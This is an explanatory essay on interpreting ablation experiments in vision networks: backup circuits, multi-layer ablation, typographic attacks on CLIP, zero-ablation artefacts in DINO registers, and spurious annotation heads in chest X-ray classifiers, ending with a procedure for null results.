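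Deleting a unit in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give different results when either of two units is enough to produce the output. Suppose the car logit is max(A, B), and both units are at 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Deleting either unit alone leaves the logit at 4, because the other unit is still at 4. In the corrupted run both units are at 0, so restoring either one raises the logit from 0 to 4.

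The table gives the car logit after each intervention. Before any intervention, the logit is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Network | Delete A | Delete B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The logit needs both units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit supplies half | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B is a dormant backup for A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
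| A is irrelevant | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If deleting A has no effect, restoring A can show whether it is a duplicate or irrelevant. The injection that Mueller recommends can also show this. Chen and colleagues used the contrast between deletion and restoration to find OR gates in GPT-2 small.

Unlike injection, restoring does not reveal a dormant backup. The researcher puts back the unit's output from the clean run, and a dormant backup's output in that run is 0 because A was producing the answer. Finding B in that network requires deleting A first, as conditional co-ablation does. Restoring also misses a unit that can't produce the answer without a partner, though deletion would find such a unit easily.

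Lietzow and colleagues moved head outputs in both directions between runs that used the same picture but different questions. To test whether a head could restore the remembered answer, they moved its output from the run that asked about the usual colour into the run that asked about the picture. For the heads in these groups, this changed at most 2.6% of answers, so no single head was enough to bring back "red". Moving outputs the other way changed 26.9% to 74.0% of answers. The paper cites those higher figures as evidence that the heads can restore the remembered answer, but moving outputs in that direction replaces a memory signal with a visual one and pushes the answer towards "blue". This is a resample ablation, which tests whether the model needs the head.

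## Ablating a circuit at several layers

A joint ablation can reveal a backup only if the backup is among the deleted units. A researcher can instead remove the signal itself, without knowing which units might produce it. If the network represents wheels as one direction in the residual stream, she can subtract each vector's component along that direction, as in linear concept erasure.

Ablating a wheel detector at a single layer may not be enough to remove the wheel signal from later layers. The vectors for the image patches still contain the edges and textures that the detector uses, and skip connections carry early signals past the ablated layer. Any later layer can compute the wheel signal again from this information.

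### A signal that comes back

Suppose a three-layer network keeps two running totals for a photograph, a wheel signal *w* and a car signal *c*, which both start at 0. The photograph's patches contain wheel-like edges of strength 4, which the researcher does not change. Each layer reads the current totals, then adds relu(4 − *w*) to *w* and relu(*w* − *c*) to *c*. It therefore tops up the wheel signal from the patches and the car signal from the wheel signal. The car logit is the final value of *c*.

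The table gives *w* and *c* after each layer, once any removal has set *w* to 0.

| Wheel signal removed | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Car logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| After layer 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| After every layer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

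Removing the wheel signal after any single layer doesn't change the logit. If the researcher removes it after layer 1, layer 2 restores it and layer 3 can still use it. If she removes it after layer 2 or 3, the network has already turned it into a car signal. If she removes it after every layer, no layer receives it and the logit falls to 0.

Removing the signal after layers 1 and 2 would have been enough here. But researchers rarely know which layers of a real network use a signal, so removing it after every layer is the safer test.

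### Total and direct effects

Removing a signal after every layer blocks the later layers' response but doesn't measure it. To measure it, a researcher can compare an ablation's total effect with its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the output when later layers can respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when she holds the later layers' outputs at their values from the intact network. If ablating a late head lowers the car logit by 3 with later layers held fixed and by 1 when they can respond, their response restored 2. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as this difference for a single unit.

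The comparison can fail when a signal affects the output only through later layers, as it does in the toy network. The table shows what happens when the researcher removes the wheel signal once, after layer 1.

| Later layers | Final wheel signal | Car logit |
|---|---|---|
| Free to respond | 4 | 4 |
| Held at their clean outputs | 0 | 4 |
| Only their wheel outputs held | 0 | 0 |

Later layers compensate for the ablation, so the total effect on the car logit is zero. The direct effect is also zero, because holding layer 2 at its clean output preserves the 4 that it adds to the car signal, even though the wheel signal behind that 4 is gone. Comparing the two effects therefore misses the compensation. A researcher can detect it in two ways. She can measure the wheel signal itself, which stays at 4 when later layers are free to respond and falls to 0 when they are held. Or she can hold only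 the later layers' wheel outputs and let them recompute everything else, in which case the car logit drops to 0.

### Misleading text in CLIP

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors for a list of class names. In a typographic attack, someone writes a word such as "goose" across a photograph of a cat, and CLIP may then classify the photograph as a goose.

Written text is a convenient signal for testing ablation at several layers because researchers can add it to any photograph and know which patches contain it. They also expect a successful ablation to raise accuracy on photographs with misleading text, whereas general damage to a network usually lowers accuracy.

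Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the signal from written text in five OpenCLIP image encoders. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, wrote the name of a wrong class on each, and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and passed 99% at the last layer. Attention blocks tended to raise the probes' accuracy and MLP blocks tended to lower it, so the researchers searched for a circuit only among the attention heads.

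To rank the heads, they put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where the class token's attention went:

$$T_h = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to patches with text}}{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to all patches}}$$

If a head's attention to the patches totals 0.5, and 0.4 of this total goes to text, the photograph adds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the head's score. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after these heads.

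A head that attends to text doesn't necessarily pass the word on, so Hufe and colleagues chose the final circuit by ablation. They went down the ranking and zeroed each head's output to the class token. They kept the ablation if it raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text, and otherwise restored the head. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by a total of 1 percentage point, or when ten ablations in a row had brought no improvement.

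| Network | Heads ablated | Accuracy with misleading text | After ablation | After blurring the text instead | Change on ordinary photographs | Change in word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 points | −30.5 points |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 | −30.3 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 | −12.2 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 | −13.7 |
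| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 | −20.4 |

Ablating at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points. Ablating the circuit also helped on photographs of objects with notes stuck to them, with gains of 12 to 17 points on one benchmark. The largest losses on other ordinary images were 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food, both in ViT-L.

Blurring gives a rough idea of how complete the circuit is, because it removes the text from the image itself and no layer can recover it. In ViT-B, ablating the heads achieved 92% of the gain from blurring, but in ViT-G it achieved only 67%. After the ablation, the three largest networks also still picked the right word from a short list more than half of the time. Some text evidently reaches the class token without passing through the circuit.

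This is expected because the ablation leaves the patches unchanged, so any remaining head can still read the text from them. The search can also miss exact duplicates, since ablating either one alone brings no gain.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. In each circuit head, they set the share of attention that the class token gives to itself at values from 0 to 1, and rescaled its attention to the patches to make up the rest. The attack weakened as attention to the patches fell. This is good evidence that these heads carry the text information, but it doesn't show whether other heads change their outputs in response to the ablation. Testing that would require holding the later heads at their clean outputs and comparing the result with the ordinary ablation.

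### Finding the text heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled photographs to measure accuracy after each ablation. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead chose heads based on what the heads encode. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on the last fifth of each network's layers, which finds a separate set of features for each head. They then scored the heads in two ways.

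A feature's clarity score is the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that most activate it. A feature for mallards scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for text scores low because it responds to book covers, watermarks and product labels, which have little else in common. Liu and colleagues selected heads whose average clarity was more than one standard deviation below their layer's average, a method that needs no labels or added text.

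The text attribution score uses gradients to estimate how strongly each patch promotes a feature. It divides the average influence of patches with text by the sum of that average and the average for the other patches. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.75. The researchers know which patches contain text because they add it themselves, but they also need a small set of synthetic attacks to set the threshold.

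In the selected heads, the ablation moves all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. Each head still produces an output, but it contains nothing taken directly from the patches. A gated version intervenes only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on photographs without text.

The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP networks, as Liu and colleagues measured it.

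| Intervention | Ordinary photographs | Mixed attacks (RTA-100) | Notes on objects (Disentangling) | Text edited into scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Low clarity, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| High text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |

Part of the lead over Dyslexify comes from the experimental set-up. In Hufe and colleagues' own results, Dyslexify averages 68.5% on the mixed attacks and 70.7% on the notes. Selecting heads by clarity lowered the largest network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points, more than the average loss across networks, but gating reduced this to 0.4 points.

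Liu and colleagues also ran a control that Hufe and colleagues had not reported. For each network, they drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity, and applied the same intervention. On average, the random sets raised accuracy under attack by at most 7.9 points, and in three of the five networks they lowered it. But the best random set in each network raised it by 11.7 to 16.5 points. In the largest network, the best random set raised it by 12.6 points, compared with 12.8 for the chosen heads. A rise in accuracy under attack is therefore weaker evidence for a particular circuit than it seems. The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which averaged 3.9 to 11.6 points for random sets, is stronger evidence.

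In a vision-language model, random heads did about as well as the selected ones on easy and medium attacks, and worse only on hard ones. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their selection is superior there.

The selected heads may not respond specifically to words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text attribution score ranked the heads almost identically in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98). Even a blank border gave a fairly good ranking in that network, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general.

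### Removing a direction along a circuit of connections

Moving attention or zeroing heads removes everything that those heads take from the patches. Żukowska and colleagues removed only the part of the signal associated with text, throughout a circuit of connections. To find the circuit, they used the method that had found circuits for single classes, but reversed the roles of the images. The normal activity came from a photograph with text and the replacement from the same photograph without text, so the search kept the connections that carry the effect of the text.

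For every component that sends a signal along the circuit, they compared its normalised outputs on photographs with and without text. The average difference is a text direction *v*, which they computed separately for each patch position. They then changed each output *h* to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\text{relu}\!\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right) v$$

With α = 1, this removes the component along *v* completely, but only if it points towards text. If *v* = (1, 0), an output of (6, 2) becomes (0, 2), while (−6, 2) stays the same.

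The test used a CLIP ViT-B/32 and 13 attack words. Attack success is the share of photographs for which the network's top prediction is the written attack word.

| Text in the photograph | Attack success | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
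| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength α that cuts attack success by 90%, so the size of that fall is not itself a finding. At that strength, ordinary accuracy fell by about 1 point for text inside the picture and 7 points for text along the border. The ablation recovered only 69% of the accuracy lost to the attack for one large word, and 47% for border text. The network had stopped answering with the written word but often still gave a wrong answer.

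Random circuits of the same size did not produce the same pattern. Restricting the removal to early layers also reduced attack success. This could be consistent with the late rise that Hufe and colleagues found, because their probes read only the class token, whereas Żukowska and colleagues also changed the patches. Text could be present in the patches from early on and reach the class token later, in which case removing it early from the patches would leave later heads with less to recover.

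### When the ablation does the damage

The main objection to ablating at many layers is that each replacement disturbs the network, and the disturbances can build up. A large drop in performance might then be weak evidence that the network relies on the signal the researcher meant to remove.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a clear case. Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra vectors that correspond to no part of the image and give the network somewhere to store information about the whole of it. Parodi and colleagues studied DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 with registers, each of which has four. They replaced all four registers after every block, using four kinds of replacement:

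- zeros
- the average register values at that layer, taken from 5,000 images
- random noise with the same mean and variance
- register values from other images, shuffled separately at each layer

They then measured classification accuracy and scored segmentation, which assigns a class to each patch, by the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The table gives results for the small versions of both networks.

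| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 classification | DINOv3 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| Averages | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
| Other images' values | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% |

On these tasks, the networks need plausible values in their registers, but not the values for the particular image. Setting the registers to zero greatly reduces DINOv3's performance, while the other replacements, which also remove the information about each image, have almost no effect. A researcher who tested only zeros would wrongly conclude that DINOv3 depends heavily on that information.

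The disturbance from zeroing grew from layer to layer. By the last layer of DINOv3, zeroing had changed the attention patterns 177 times as much as substituting averages had, on a measure of the difference between distributions. But Parodi and colleagues always intervened at all layers, so their results don't show how much less damage zeroing at one layer would do.

Two further tests make the result more convincing. Replacing the class token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance, so such replacements can reveal dependence. Zeroing four random patches lowered the small networks' scores by at most 1 point, so zeroing is not equally harmful everywhere. The evidence is weaker for DINOv3 than for DINOv2 in one respect, because plausible replacements hardly changed DINOv3's patch vectors (cosine similarity of at least 0.998) and so may have changed the registers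 very little.

Zeroing can also create a false sign of redundancy. In the larger DINOv3, zeroing one register at a time lowered accuracy by 1.7, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9 points, a total of 5.2. Zeroing all four together lowered it by 36.5 points, an interaction of 31.3. But replacing all four with their averages left accuracy at 73.4%, against 73.3% in the intact network, so the interaction is not good evidence that the registers back each other up.

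### Controls for a multi-layer ablation

A researcher who ablates a circuit that detects wheels by setting its activations to zero at every layer should repeat the test with more plausible values. She could use the circuit's average activations at each layer, or its activations on a copy of the photograph with the wheels removed. If she uses an edited photograph, the values for all layers should come from the same copy so that they are consistent with each other. If only zeros cause damage, the network may not need the circuit's information.

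She should also test the ablation on photographs without wheels. Any drop in performance there comes from the intervention itself, as the border-text experiment showed.

Random sets of units provide another comparison, but one set is not enough, because Liu and colleagues' 20 draws varied widely. When the ablation removes a direction, the control must also match the size of the change. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes the vector by only about 3.6% of its length. If the wheel direction accounts for 10% of the squared length, removing it changes the vector by 32%. A fair control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part that the real ablation removed.

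The control should also use the same random direction at every layer, as Kousar and Zia's aligned controls for MambaVision do. Otherwise, the control will be too mild.

Finally, she should compare removal at single layers with removal at every layer, for both the circuit and the control. Suppose removing the wheel signal at any one layer lowers the margin by at most 0.1, and removing it at every layer lowers the margin by 3. If the control's effect also grows from 0.1 to nearly 3, accumulated disturbance explains the result. If the control's effect reaches only 0.3, the network probably does depend on the wheel signal, and removing it at single layers didn't show this. She can also test whether later layers had been restoring the signal or had already used it. To do this, she can remove the signal once, early in the network, and measure it at each later layer, first with those layers free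 to respond and then with their wheel outputs held fixed.

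## How to tell a backed-up circuit from an unused one

The reason for a null result matters most when an engineer wants to stop a classifier from using a misleading cue, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. She deletes the units that detect the stamp, and the diagnoses stay the same. The classifier may never have used the stamp, in which case she has nothing to fix, or it may still be using it through backup units that she also needs to delete.

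### A head that attends to X-ray annotations

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) faced this problem in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, where they wanted to find the part of a vision transformer that detects the patient numbers and hospital labels often present in chest X-rays. Earlier studies had found that classifiers for COVID-19 and pneumonia can learn to recognise such signs of an image's origin instead of the disease.

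They ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through a ViT-Base and examined where the class token's attention went in each of the 144 heads. Head 10 in layer 8, or L8H10, stood out. On the first X-ray they examined, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of text in the top left corner, while no other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch. They then calculated for every X-ray

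$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average attention to the 9 patches in the top left corner}}{\text{average attention to the 36 patches in the centre}}$$

The ratio was above 2 in 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%), and averaged 57.5 in these and 0.77 in the other 77. The first X-ray was extreme, though. Across the 123, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention.

Next, they painted out the corner with texture copied from the surrounding tissue. L8H10's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Its attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the 123 X-rays with a high ratio and hardly changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that the head responds to something in the corner, most likely the text.

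Finally, they ablated the head in a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into five categories, including "pneumonia" and "no finding". They also zeroed it together with two other heads, L7H2 and L9H3. The table shows how many predictions changed.

| Heads ablated | All 200 X-rays | The 123 with a high ratio | The other 77 | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

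The group figures in the last row imply 21 changed predictions, or 10.5%, so one of the numbers is slightly off. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed if the ablation affected both equally, so neither result suggests that the ablation affected annotated X-rays more. In another classifier, ablating L8H10 changed only one prediction in 200.

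Muhumuza and Kalenzi thought the first null result could mean either that the annotation signal was too weak to matter or that other heads also carried it. They concluded that the three-head ablation ruled out a weak signal and confirmed that the network encodes the annotation redundantly.

### Why a second null result does not confirm redundancy

Both null results would also occur if the model didn't use the head. The table compares three explanations. In it, "no effect" means no more effect on X-rays with annotations than on those without.

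| Explanation | Ablate L8H10 | Ablate all three heads | Paint out the annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier ignores the annotation | No effect | No effect | Diagnosis stays the same |
| The three heads back one another up | No effect | Larger effect with annotations | Diagnosis changes |
| L8H10 has backups among other heads | No effect | No effect | Diagnosis changes |

The three-head ablation did no extra damage to performance on the X-rays with annotations. This counts against redundancy, because extra damage would have supported it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts out thinking the three explanations equally likely. She thinks a null result has a 95% chance if the classifier ignores the annotation or if the backups are elsewhere, but only a 20% chance if the three heads back one another up. After the null result, the probability that the classifier ignores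 the annotation should rise from 33% to 45%, and the combined probability of the two redundancy explanations should fall from 67% to 55%.

The increase from 5% to 10% of predictions doesn't help distinguish a backed-up circuit from an unused one either. Deleting three heads disturbs a network more than deleting one, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not compare their result with that of deleting three random heads.

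They had also chosen L7H2 and L9H3 only because those heads' attention was unusually focused. But neither head puts more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch, which they say is comparable to many unfocused heads, and both attend mostly to nearby patches. They report no test of whether either head attends to annotations, so the two may have nothing to do with the text, which makes them poor candidates for a backup.

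Another problem is that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found L8H10 in one trained network and ablated it in two others, classifiers that developers had published on Hugging Face. *vit-chest-xray*, by codewithdark, describes ten epochs of training on CheXpert. *vit-xray-pneumonia-classification*, by lxyuan, describes starting from a different version of Google's ViT-Base from the one in which Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head. A head can keep its role through such training. When they fine-tuned their own network on X-rays, L8H10 still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. But they don't report its attention in the two classifiers they ablated.

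The network with this head had learned from ordinary photographs, not X-rays, so the head's attention to the corner can't be a shortcut learned for diagnosing disease. The head may simply respond to contrast, which was higher in the corners that attracted it. Fine-tuning could have taught later layers to use the head's output, but the head's attention alone doesn't show that this happened.

The comparison between groups is weak as well. Muhumuza and Kalenzi sorted the X-rays by L8H10's own attention and did not check which contained annotations. The groups are also small. Ablating L8H10 changed 6 of 123 predictions in one group and 4 of 77 in the other, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −7 to +6 percentage points for the difference. (The published *p*-values probably compare changes in the classifier's confidence, because these counts would give a *p*-value of about 0.9.) The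 head could have a modest effect on X-rays with annotations, and this experiment would miss it.

### Painting out the annotation and checking the diagnosis

The missing test is to give the classifier each X-ray with and without its annotation and see whether the diagnosis or its margin changes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi made copies with the annotations painted out, but they report only how L8H10's attention changed. If neither the diagnosis nor its margin changes, the annotation has no effect on the output for a backup to preserve. If either changes, the classifier uses the annotation, although it may do so entirely through heads other than L8H10.

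Painting over part of an X-ray can itself disturb a classifier, so the researcher should paint over an equally large area without text as a control. She should also look at individual X-rays, because an annotation that raises the margin on some and lowers it on others could have an average effect of zero.

A diagnosis can also stay unchanged because the image repeats a cue. If a hospital's name appears in two corners, for example, painting out one leaves the other. The researcher should remove all the annotations together, and also paste one into X-rays that have none.

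The classifier trained on CheXpert may have learned to use the stamps in that dataset but still ignore unfamiliar ones in the COVID-19 collection. A null result on the COVID-19 X-rays would therefore not rule out a shortcut on CheXpert X-rays.

A skin cancer study shows why a pasted cue needs careful checking. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a ResNet50 on photographs in which 46% of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby. A classifier that used the patch as a sign of a benign lesion should miss more cancers when a patch is present. To test this, they pasted patches onto half of the malignant test images.

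| Test images | Original classifier | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The original classifier was about as accurate on malignant images with pasted patches as on those without. It may have barely used patches, or the pasted patches may not have looked enough like real ones. The results after retraining make the second explanation more plausible. The retraining set included malignant images with pasted patches, and afterwards the classifier recognised cancer more often when a pasted patch was present, perhaps because it had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

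Le and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch instead when there is one. Retraining the last layer turned off neurons that respond only to patches but kept some of these mixed ones. An X-ray classifier could likewise detect annotations through heads that don't look like annotation detectors. Muhumuza and Kalenzi may be right that their search missed some components that carry the annotation signal, but there is no reason to look for those components until they show that the annotation affects the diagnosis.

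### Edits that changed the output

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports an early edit in which the researchers measured a misleading cue's effect on the output before they deleted anything. The paper introduced MILAN, a program that describes what a neuron responds to, based on the 15 images that activate it most. To create the cue, the researchers trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. They then tested it on images with a random class name in the corner. The misleading text lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 58.8%, so the researchers knew there was an effect to remove.

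MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units it examined mentioned text, words or letters. The researchers deleted these units one at a time, starting with those whose individual deletion did the least harm on images like the training ones. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, recovering 44% of the lost accuracy. However, the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop. Without those images, they would have stopped at 8 units and gained 3.1 points. Ranking all the units in the same way and deleting from that list gained less than 1 point, so limiting the deletions to text units helped.

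More than half of the loss remained, but the 287 text units still working could explain that without a backup. The order of deletion may also have spared the units that read text best. Any name printed in the images used for the ranking was correct, so deleting a unit that read text well would lower accuracy and place that unit later in the deletion order.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports an edit that ablated only one feature per class. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and a ViT had learned to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car". The researchers traced the class back to a graffiti feature in layer 9 and ablated it. They did the same for six other classes, for example removing a bird-feeder feature for "hummingbird" and a eucalyptus feature for "koala".

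The researchers measured the result by comparing photographs of each class with photographs that contained only the misleading cue. For freight cars, where the misleading cue is graffiti, the AUC is the probability that a random photograph of a freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a random photograph of graffiti without a freight car.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC over the seven classes |
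|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

SpuFix is an earlier method that uses all the training images of a class to find and suppress its misleading cues. Ablating a single feature achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. The paper gives no separate result for freight cars and does not compare the edit with ablating random features, so it is unclear how much the graffiti feature contributed.

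This edit shows that no backup fully replaced the deleted features, but it doesn't show that only one unit detects graffiti. The feature is a direction in the residual stream, so if five heads each wrote the same graffiti signal along it, ablating the feature would remove all five copies. Ablating one head would remove only one copy, which is another reason a null result from L8H10 alone is hard to interpret.

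Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used a different method of finding features and also found that a ViT links graffiti to "freight car". Another of their experiments included a control that the seven-class edit lacks, the ablation of random features. They used a CLIP image encoder and a linear classifier, trained on a dataset in which the background usually matches the bird, to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The classifier recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. Ablating features associated with just one type of background raised this to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 95%. Ablating the same number of random active features lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so general disturbance can't explain the gain.

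### A procedure for null results

In each of these edits, changing the image had a known effect on the output, and the researchers could measure how much of that effect the ablation removed. The same measure is useful after a null result. The cue effect is the margin on the original image minus the margin for the same class on a copy without the cue. The cue might be an annotation on an X-ray or the wheels of a sports car. General damage from an ablation affects both images, so much of it cancels out.

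A researcher whose ablation had no visible effect can then work through these steps, which cover the five situations behind a null result:

1. Measure the margin instead of accuracy, on images where the circuit should matter, and calculate the largest effect that the test could have missed. If the margin falls, the circuit contributes and the result wasn't really null. If the test could have missed an important effect, she needs more images.
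2. Remove the cue from the image while the network is intact. If the margin stays the same, and adding the cue to other images does nothing either, the network doesn't use the cue on those images. She can stop looking for a backup. If the margin changes, some part of the network uses the cue.
3. Check that the circuit responds to the cue in the same trained network that she ablated, and replace its output with its output on the copy without the cue. If the circuit doesn't respond there, she has tested the wrong units. If the cue effect falls with this replacement, the earlier ablation had failed to isolate the circuit's contribution.
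4. Keep the circuit ablated and look for units that now matter more than they did before, for example with conditional co-ablation. She should use only half of the images for this search. If she finds none, she has no evidence of a backup, although a search can miss diffuse redundancy or two backups that can each replace the circuit.
5. On the other half of the images, measure the cue effect without the circuit, without the candidate backups and without both. She should repeat this with size-matched controls.

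The last step separates several possibilities, shown here with an invented cue effect of 2.

| What the network does | Intact | Without the circuit | Without the candidates | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the candidates but not the circuit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Can use either the circuit or the candidates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Can use other units instead | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

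The circuit is backed up only if the cue effect survives the loss of either set alone but not of both together, and the controls leave most of the effect intact. If the effect survives the loss of both, the circuit might be unused, or it might have another backup that the researcher hasn't found.

When either the candidate set or the suspected backup is enough on its own, a researcher should also record how active each one is before and after ablating the other, to tell duplicates from a dormant backup. If the suspected backup becomes active only after the candidate set is ablated, the intact network wasn't using it. But the suspected backup may instead turn out to be the circuit that the intact network uses.

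### Can redundancy excuse any failed prediction?

Claims about circuits become impossible to refute when "redundancy" is only a name for an ablation that has no effect. If the ablation changes the output, the circuit is taken to matter, and if it doesn't, the circuit is assumed to have a backup.

When ablating three heads did not produce the effect they were looking for, Muhumuza and Kalenzi concluded that still more components carry the signal. They also write that better ablation methods can't solve the problem. They call their null result a specific and falsifiable claim about how networks encode information, but if every failed ablation only means that the signal has more carriers, no ablation could count against that claim, though painting out the annotation still could.

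A claim of redundancy is testable if it specifies the cue's effect on the output, which units provide the backup, and how much more those units should matter once the circuit is gone. A researcher can write these down before the joint ablation, along with how many candidate sets of units she will try. If the joint ablation then has no more effect than its controls, the claim about those units has failed. She can propose other units, but she should count the failure as evidence against redundancy and correct for the number of sets she has tried, since one of many may pass by chance.

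Some claims of redundancy pass such tests. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small and stopped their candidate backup heads from responding to the loss. The margin fell much further than when they did the same to random heads. The candidates could have failed this test, so the result supports the claim that they are backups in a way that a second null result would not.
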